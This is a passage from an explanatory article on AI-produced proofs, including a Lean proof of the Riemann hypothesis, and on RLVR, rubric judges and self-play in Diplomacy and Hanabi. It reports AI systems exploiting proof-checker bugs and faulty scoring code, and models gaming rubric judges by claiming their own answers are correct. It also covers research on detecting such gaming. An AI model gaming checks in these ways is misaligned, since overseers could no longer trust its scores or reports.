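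The second stage supposes that a zero has a real part greater than 1/2. Such a zero would add a wave to the combined sum. Because the proof builds the combination in a way that prevents the wave from cancelling out, the wave would rise above the bound in some distant range. That contradicts the first stage, so no such zero exists.

The last stage uses a known symmetry. A zero with a real part of 0.4 would have a mirror image at 0.6, which the second stage has already ruled out. That leaves only the line at 1/2. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* shows that nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, since the other two use familiar kinds of argument.

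The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Quanta Magazine contrasts the proof with other recent AI proofs because it seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him towards the end. We can't tell from either account how much of the proof Claude could have found with a less expert partner.

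### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files, with a four-page note instead of a paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They checked four things:

| What they checked | How |
|---|---|
| The formal statement means the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
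| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and not a similar one | Two separate tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Every step is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

The first check was easier than it would have been for the classification of finite simple groups. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had led a project to add the zeta function to Mathlib, and had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Anyone could see what Alpöge had proved by reading this short statement, which people had written before the proof existed.

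The fourth check was especially important because AI systems had recently become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Lean's creator published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response. Claude, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and a fault in the software that runs con-leche could still cause an error. Breitner therefore also produced a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same fault. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he had not seen any AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

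Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Any step left unproved with Lean's placeholder "sorry" would have appeared as an extra axiom.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo of Stanford University released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that a colleague described as developed without AI. Mathematicians, with help from AI models, soon reported problems in the draft, according to IANS (2026). Although Masullo's proof was written for people to read, its status was still uncertain when Alpöge's, which nobody could read, had already passed every check.

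### Can anyone read the proof?

Experts told Quanta Magazine that they could not make sense of the outline in the four-page note, and one said that only the Lean code gave any reason to take it seriously. Alpöge mentioned an ordinary-language version more than 250,000 pages long. He later called that figure a joke and said the length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

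Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article in Chinese, reports that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the proof's code. The rest built the tools for it, many of them well-known theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Volunteers tried to cut code that the theorem did not use, but they could remove only about 8%, and their trimmed version did not compile.

On 25 November, five days after the original was released, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a complete rewrite produced with Claude. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Another has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations for human readers. An ordinary computer can check the short edition in one or two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful machine. Rubinstein confirmed that the rewrite proves exactly the same theorems.

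By early December, mathematicians had written parts of an account in ordinary mathematical language, but not a complete one. Rubinstein's working draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and derives the Riemann hypothesis from a single main inequality. The draft reduces this inequality to thirteen simpler statements, which it leaves unproved. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that builds on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's draft. It too leaves out the hardest part, the estimate that comes from the chain of theta lifts. People can therefore see how the hypothesis follows from the estimate, but they still depend on Lean for the estimate itself.

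People have since built on some of the earlier results. After the August paper on the zeros, Youness Lamzouri published a new proof that more than two-thirds of them are simple and on the critical line. Another mathematician then raised the figure to 67.35%, according to the references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026). Several people wrote their own Lean proofs of the quasi-Riemann results or refined them, and one used OpenAI's version to prove further theorems in number theory. Within a month, mathematicians also reproved OpenAI's 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication by explicit methods.

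This kind of follow-up work used to be good evidence that someone understood a proof, but it is weaker evidence now that AI can do much of it. Rubinstein wrote his draft with the help of three AI systems, and about half of all new mathematics papers disclose AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine. A mathematician can use a theorem in Lean, or produce a shorter proof of it, without being able to explain the original argument.

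### The dispute over proof without understanding

In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, Fields medallists objected that solving famous problems is no substitute for understanding them. Landymore reports similar doubts about the proof itself. Mathematicians want a proof to teach them something about the subject, and they learn nothing about it from a proof that nobody can follow.

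A correct proof has some value even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that the new proof removes this assumption from all of them at once. But mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, so they learned little from the result alone. They had hoped a proof would explain why the primes behave as they do, and perhaps provide methods for other problems.

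The force of the objection depends partly on how long the proof stays unreadable. The code shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, and mathematicians drafted partial explanations within two weeks, so the first version was a poor guide to how hard the proof would be to understand. But AI can now produce difficult proofs much faster than people can study them. OpenAI released 722 papers at once, and few of the problems they address will attract as many volunteers as the Riemann hypothesis did. Yates expects that producing mathematics may no longer be what limits progress.

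Some mathematicians worry about who will take responsibility for proofs that no person fully understands. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June 2026, states that credit and responsibility belong to people. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that a language model cannot fill all of an author's roles, which traditionally include taking responsibility for mistakes and answering questions about the work. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires a named person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of its text they understand.

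Others are concerned about the formal record AI is now creating. In 2024, Buzzard began a project, funded for several years, to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Claude finished the task in eleven days, producing some 14 million lines. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's ability to prove theorems and want a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean. They warn that a rushed effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. The original Riemann code shows how hard such a library can be to learn from or build on, since only one of its more than 175,000 files contained any comments.

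## Language models trained on problems with checkable answers

General language models, the kind that produced the 2026 proofs, take most of their knowledge from human text. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have also trained many of them with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics the checker usually compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs a test suite. Lean must accept every step of an AlphaProof proof, but a model trained with RLVR can earn a reward for reaching the right answer through bad reasoning.

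### One round of training

A common version of the method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a model can approach a problem with a common method that works, a rare method that also works, or a mistaken method. It writes eight answers. Two use the common method and get a reward of 1, and six use the mistaken method and get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. A simple update adds up the advantages for each approach, divides by eight to get s, multiplies the approach's probability by e^s, and rescales the probabilities so they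 add up to 1.

| Approach | Probability before | Answers in the group | s | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct method | 20% | 2 | +0.433 | 36.5% |
| Rare correct method | 5% | 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Mistake | 75% | 6 | −0.433 | 57.6% |

The chance of a correct answer rises from 25% to 42%. But the rare method, once a quarter as likely as the common one, is now only about a sixth as likely. Over many rounds it may almost disappear, even if it is the only method that works on some other problem.

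If all eight answers are wrong, each one's score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens mostly on problems beyond the model's current ability, where it most needs to learn something new.

### Base models given many attempts

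Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR adds abilities or only brings out what a model already had. They compared trained models with their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning, using pass@k: the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

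pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With four answers, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs and three contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 but lower its pass@k at large k. For example, if a base model solves each of two test problems in 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 30% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

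Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families, in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given many attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics contest. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's success. The researchers read its correct answers to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems.

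Yue and colleagues suggest that language models differ from AlphaGo Zero because there are vastly more possible texts than Go moves. A program that wrote random text would almost never earn a reward, so a language model needs pretraining to get started. But pretraining also keeps the model's attempts close to what it already tends to write. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did raise pass@k at every k they tested, because those solutions came from outside the model being trained.

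### Solutions the base model had not produced

The best-known result on the other side is ProRL (2025), which trained a model for much longer than usual and reported progress on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL Grokking Recipe* that such results are hard to interpret when the training data mix many kinds of problem. For a cleaner test, they turned an old computer game, in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by coloured tape, into puzzles written in a new programming language that no model could have seen during pretraining.

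On one family of these puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. Training with a reward only for complete solutions did not improve the model, because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. After about 100 training steps, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%, including on 100 puzzles it had not trained on.

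This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability that the base model lacked for practical purposes, though it does not prove that the base model's chance of success was zero. Its 12,800 failures, 128 on each of the 100 test puzzles, are compatible with an average success rate of about 0.02%. The result also depended on partial credit, which a test suite provides but a single right-or-wrong mark does not. On a harder family of puzzles, the same approach never produced a complete solution.

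Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, show that pass@256 can fall even as a model learns to solve new problems. They tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Early in ordinary training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems that it had solved before, so the total fell. Most updates came from problems the model could already solve sometimes, and these updates could only make its most common solutions even more common.

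Chen and colleagues therefore concentrated training on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so that even a group of attempts that all failed pushed the model away from its usual mistakes. On a 2025 contest, the trained model solved 19 of 30 problems when allowed 256 attempts for each problem, compared with 16 for the base model. On three other tests, the two models solved nearly the same share of problems with 256 attempts. The base model may also have been able to solve problems that only the trained model solved in testing, because a model that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

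Cai and colleagues obtained a larger gain by using worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, the teacher supplied solutions to 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability, and reinforcement learning then continued. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied the missing ideas, the result shows that RLVR can build on new material, but not that it can find such material alone.

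*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), the most careful check of released models, supports much of what Yue and colleagues found. Yang compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems, and separated three sources of improvement: finishing an answer within the length limit, being right more often, and solving problems on which the starting model had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting problems that only the starting model solved, the third source never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

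Yang then examined 144 physics problems that seemed to be new successes. For 121 of them, the starting models got 56 more attempts each and solved 87. The models failed to repeat another 22 successes when they answered again, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer, which left 3. Yang read the answers to the other 23 problems and found 2 more, so 5 of the 144 held up.

Yang's method is biased toward undercounting new successes, because it does not count a later success as new if the starting model ran out of space on even one of its eight attempts. With a looser rule, the figure for ProRL's second version would be 6.7 points. That model also had two of the five confirmed successes, so the average may understate the effect of long training. All 20 starting models had already learned from long worked solutions, which left less for reinforcement learning to add.

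### When training can find something new

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different base models on problems of different difficulty. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled both factors by pretraining small models themselves on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on problems of the lengths used in pretraining. But when they used reinforcement learning on problems just beyond that range, with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20.

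Reinforcement learning still depended on what the models had seen in pretraining. The researchers also wrote the same arithmetic into different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning carried a skill over to a story type that made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not to one that made up 0.1% or less. The models had 100 million parameters and the problems were artificial, so the threshold may differ for other models and problems.

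Practice on familiar steps can help a model solve unfamiliar problems, and the complete solution may be new even though no single step is. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time. The whole solution succeeds with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. If training on easier problems raises the rate per step to 95%, the probability becomes 36%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models come to solve previously unreachable problems in this way.

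Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, worked out how often a rare success has to occur. Their small models played text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The researchers controlled how often the pretraining games showed the switch to the hammer. They then calculated how many groups of attempts would probably contain at least one successful switch during a training run. If q is the chance that one attempt switches and wins, a group of N attempts contains a success with probability

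1 − (1 − q)^N

The model learned to switch in one run out of ten when this added up to 10 groups over a run, in half of the runs at about 35 groups, and in nine out of ten at 80. To reach 35 such groups with eight attempts per group, a run would need about 4,400 groups in total if q is 1 in 1,000, and 4.4 million if q is 1 in a million. The threshold varied with the training settings, and nobody has shown that it applies to large models, but the calculation explains why an idea that is impossible to learn on a small training budget can be learned on a larger one.

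The models usually learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one run, the model never tried the right tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of using that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. So reinforcement can extend a successful habit to cases where the model has never tried it.

The original claim that RLVR cannot take a model beyond its base therefore no longer holds in general, although it still describes many ordinary training runs. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that nobody can settle the question without first specifying what the base model can already do.

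Whether training adds an ability or makes an existing one more reliable matters less for the human record, because pass@k compares a model with its earlier version, not with what people have written. A base model might produce, once in a million attempts, a proof that no person has found. Training that made the proof common would add no ability by the strictest definition, but people would still gain a new theorem if they used a proof assistant to identify the correct attempts.

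### Models that set their own problems

RLVR needs a supply of problems, and people write most of them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a way for a pretrained model to set its own coding tasks. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 1 turns 4 into 9. The model then practises three kinds of task: predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and reconstructing the program from example inputs and outputs. Running the code also filters out programs that crash or give different results each time. These checks ensure that each task has a correct answer, but not that solving it teaches anything useful.

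The "zero" means that the model trains on no human-written tasks, although it has already learned programming from human code. R-Zero (2025) applies a similar idea to mathematics, where one copy of a model sets questions for another. It cannot check the answers by running a program, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. As with the chess models that learned from weak players, this vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the answers share. In Dr. Zero (2026), a question-setter and a solver improve together by using a search engine. They need no human questions or marked answers, but the documents they search are part of the human record.

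The clearest results come from games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and the result of the game determined the reward. Because moving first can be an advantage, the researchers compared each result with the recent average for the same game and side, much as Michie had done. Without this adjustment, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

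The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, unrelated to the games. The table gives results for one 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| Base model | 34.0% |
| Imitating 25,000 games by a larger model, three games | 39.7% |
| Self-play, poker only | 43.4% |
| Self-play, three games | 44.5% |

Self-play also did better than training against fixed opponents. The comparison with imitation shows that the games' content accounts for some of the gain and that self-play adds more. But the base model could solve 73% of one set of mathematics problems before it played any games. Liu and colleagues found that the model used habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values in both games and mathematics. Human text contains many examples of these habits, so the games may have taught the model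 to use them more often. A model from a different family, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2 points.

A higher average score also does not show that the reasoning improved. Yang cites work in which even spurious rewards reproduced much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gain from short training runs to models formatting their answers as expected.

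### How far the gains spread

Liu and colleagues' results show that training can help with tasks that look very different from the training problems. In Yang's comparison, the 20 models had trained mainly on mathematics, but their physics scores also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, mostly because they finished on time and were right more often. In Sun and colleagues' study, a model trained to simulate bouncing balls solved 60% to 70% of some problems that combined skills it had practised separately. But its score stayed near zero on problems that called for a different kind of insight, such as finding a starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly.

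Improvement can also be limited to the problems used in training. In a small experiment by Yang, repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not improve results on 293 other hard problems or on a separate test.

In all of these cases, skill transferred from one checkable task to another. This makes it plausible that careful reasoning learned in mathematics would help with a legal argument or a business plan, but it does not test whether it would. Measuring improvement in writing or open-ended advice requires someone to judge the answers, and developers face the same difficulty when they try to train on such tasks directly.

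### Rubrics and model judges

One substitute for a checker is a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. A language model acts as judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose a rubric for advice to a tenant facing eviction gives 3 points for explaining the notice period, 2 for suggesting where to get help and 1 for listing useful documents. An answer that does only the first two gets 5 of the 6 points. A longer answer that does all three gets all 6, even if it adds a false statement about the law that no criterion covers.

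Training leads models to exploit gaps between what a rubric rewards and what makes a good answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat its base model when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers as a whole. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more than it penalised long-windedness, factual errors and irrelevant material. Better judges would not have fixed this, because the judges were applying the rubric correctly.

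Judges also make mistakes. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that models learned to assert that their own answers were correct, and that the judge could reward them for it. Scores fell when a revised judge had to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. At one point in training, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts. On those prompts, only parts of the reward outside the rubric, such as a length penalty, could favour one answer over another.

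*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias favors long answers, flattery and claims of success. The score is quality plus bias, so if quality falls from 0.60 to 0.55 while bias grows from 0 to 0.25, the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and the training appears to be working. AlphaEvolve exploited faulty scoring code in a similar way, but a mathematically impossible score could reveal that fault. The same check doesn't work for advice, because no theorem rules out full marks for a bad answer.

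Researchers cannot observe true quality directly, so they look for signs that the score no longer reflects it. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. If the first judge's scores rise while the second's fall, the model is probably learning to score well with the first judge without giving better answers. A constant bias in either judge cannot produce this pattern, because it would shift all of that judge's scores equally.

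*Rubric Dropout* also proposes a remedy: leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair flaws in the rubric before training starts. Other projects extend self-play to these tasks. *G-Zero* (2026) covers open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the question-setter and solver. The judge's errors may grow along with those of the models it marks if they are all trained together.

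A second judge cannot reveal a weakness that it shares with the first. If both give higher scores to confident, well-organised answers, their scores will rise together while the advice gets worse. Experts could compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, or follow up with the people who took the advice, but both methods would be far too slow and expensive for scoring the thousands of attempts that training needs.

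## Diplomacy: self-play when success depends on human conventions

The rules of the board game Diplomacy determine the score of every finished game, so a program can train without a judge. But each player's score depends heavily on how the others cooperate, so a program that does well among copies of itself may do badly among people.

Seven players, each in charge of a power such as France or Austria, compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Every turn, the players write orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move, help an army cross water, or support another unit, including a rival's. An attacker needs support to dislodge a defender, and the supporting order must match the attacker's move exactly, so a small misunderstanding can ruin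 an attack.

Only one player can win Diplomacy outright, but players rarely do so without help from rivals. In the full game, players negotiate privately between turns and can break their promises. In the "no-press" version, they can communicate only through their moves.

If nobody wins, each player's score in this research is usually the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Players with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

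### Why two players are a special case

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a strategy for each side that guarantees at least a fixed average result, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. Suitable self-play methods converge on such strategies given enough computing power and memory, although KataGo's exploitable weakness at Go shows that real programs can fall short.

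The guarantee also covers games between programs that trained separately. If each has a strategy that secures at least half the points on average, neither can average more than half against the other, so both average exactly half.

This argument fails with seven players. Their shares in Diplomacy still add up to 100%, but two players can both take share from a third if they manage to work together. In a simpler game that isolates the problem, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each gets a point if they pass safely.

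| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1 point each | 0 points each |
| You keep right | 0 points each | 1 point each |

Suppose a group of programs learns by driving with each other, and 60% of them keep left at first. Keeping left then earns 0.6 points on average and keeping right earns 0.4, so training makes keeping left more common until they all do it. A group that starts with 40% on the left will end up on the right for the same reason. Both groups score perfectly among themselves, but a driver who joins the other group crashes every time. More self-play would not help, since no program can gain by switching sides alone. The table contains all the rules of this game, but a program can't work out from them which side people drive on in a particular country.

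### DORA: no human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). AlphaZero's tree search is not suited to Diplomacy's simultaneous moves, and a player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders. DORA therefore uses one network to propose up to 50 combinations for each player and another to evaluate the positions they lead to. It then looks for an approximate equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by changing alone, and trains both networks on the result.

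A good combination of orders that the first network never proposes would never enter training. DORA therefore also changes the orders of units around one place on the map in promising combinations, and adds the best new version if it does better than the original. In one position, only two of Austria's more than four million combinations could dislodge a French army and block its escape, so random guessing would almost never find either.

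The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria. Five of the best players of this version, including the top-ranked one, practiced as much as they liked, then played 26 games against it. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of its games against it.

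In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one program among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead.

| Single program | Six others | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

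The last two rows are the best evidence that DORA had the same problem as the drivers. They compare two players trained by the same method from different random starting points. Each scored well below 14.3% when it played against six copies of the other. If the difference between them had only been one of strength, the stronger player should have scored above 14.3%.

Bakhtin and colleagues also began self-play with networks trained on human games. Their best version scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. Despite starting from human play, the extra training had probably moved its play away from the habits that SearchBot had learned from people.

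Self-play without human games produced superhuman play in six-player poker, so the number of players is not the whole explanation. Self-play may have worked there because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

### Diplodocus: self-play with a pull towards human play

The next program, Diplodocus, kept most of DORA's training method but added a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate people. It gives each action a a probability τ(a). Planning then chooses actions roughly in proportion to

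τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the score the action is expected to bring, and λ sets the strength of the pull towards human play. Suppose people choose a familiar action 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, with expected scores of 20% and 25%. If λ is 0.1, the program will choose the unusual action about 15% of the time. If λ is 0.01, it will do so 94% of the time.

Diplodocus used a range of values for λ when predicting the other players, since some people stick to familiar play more than others. For its own orders after the first turn, it used a very small λ, so it could play more freely while still predicting human-like behaviour from the others.

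The researchers tested four programs (DORA, BRBot, and two versions of Diplodocus) in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The rankings cover the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

| Program | Use of human games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
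| Diplodocus-High | Pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Pull towards human play, weaker in training | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training against an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is fairly convincing, but its lead over BRBot could easily be chance. The tournament is better evidence for using human games than for Diplodocus's particular way of using them. DORA's 13% was close to an even share, so self-play had taught it enough to compete with ordinary players. But the same approach had produced a program that beat the top specialists at the two-player version.

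Diplodocus found unusual strategies despite the pull towards human play. According to *AI Finds A Way*, it often abandoned areas people would consider vital and pushed into others that were easier to defend. It is hard to tell whether these strategies were improvements. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three experts to assess the programs' play without knowing which program was which. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very strong, but the third thought it very weak and criticised it for leaving its own territory on doubtful adventures. The experts had seen different games, which may explain part of the disagreement. In backgammon, a program could settle such a question by playing out the position against itself thousands of times. In Diplomacy, that would show only how copies of the program respond to a strategy, not how people do.

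### Cicero: negotiation in English

Language is a convention, so there is no reason to expect programs that invent their own through self-play to arrive at English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues therefore taught their program, Cicero, to negotiate from human examples. They took a language model pretrained on internet text and trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games, labelling each message with the actions its sender and recipient seemed to be planning.

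During a game, Cicero's planning system, which was similar to that of Diplodocus, predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation. It then chose Cicero's orders and gave the language model a plan to write about. For example, a plan to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's help might lead to a message asking for support there. Filters then removed many messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away too much. The self-play that trained the planner relied on correlations between the moves people made after talking, rather than on simulated conversations, which would have required too much computation.

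Cicero played 40 games in an online league against opponents who were not told during the games that one player was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. These scores do not show how much of its success came from negotiation rather than good tactics. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion.

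### Hanabi: compatible play without human games

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. Players build stacks of cards in order, but each player can see everyone's cards except their own. They may give a limited number of hints about colour or number, and the game ends after three wrong plays.

Experienced players read more into a hint than its literal meaning. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how likely each card people played was to fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. In games between two people, plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this. For pairs of rule-based programs, the gap was −0.6 points. The gap in human games shows that people's choice of hints carried information beyond the hints' literal meaning. It does not prove that the players shared a convention, because a partner who tends to point out playable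 cards would also create a gap.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested how well programs play with partners like these. They built artificial partners from more than 100,000 two-player games between people, and let other programs learn from at most 1,858 games. The highest possible score is 25.

| Training method | Human games | Average score with human-like partners |
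|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.04 |
| Self-play with an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

The human-like partners averaged 22.76 among themselves. Ordinary self-play did poorly, as in Diplomacy, but Off-Belief Learning came close to the human-like score without any human games. This method prevents copies of a program from developing a private code. At the first level, the program treats its partner's past actions as if they were random, so it takes hints only literally. At the second level, it interprets actions as if a first-level player had chosen them, and so on. The program in the table reached level four.

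This result weakens the case that a program needs human examples to cooperate with people. Some human conventions are not arbitrary, and a program can work them out by starting from literal meanings and reasoning about a sensible partner. But the artificial partners all came from one online community with published conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues did not test the programs with people. A driver also could not use this kind of reasoning to work out which side of the road to drive on, because neither side has a literal meaning to start from.

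Research on Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen, offers another partial solution. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained one program across a vast number of computer-generated kitchens, and it cooperated better with people than a program trained with varied partners did. A fixed routine that works in one kitchen may fail in the next, which probably encourages a program to respond to what its partner is doing. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners and outperformed earlier methods. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), programs still generally scored lower with people than with other programs, which the paper attributes to differences in the participants' experience of the game.

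### Half an hour of human driving

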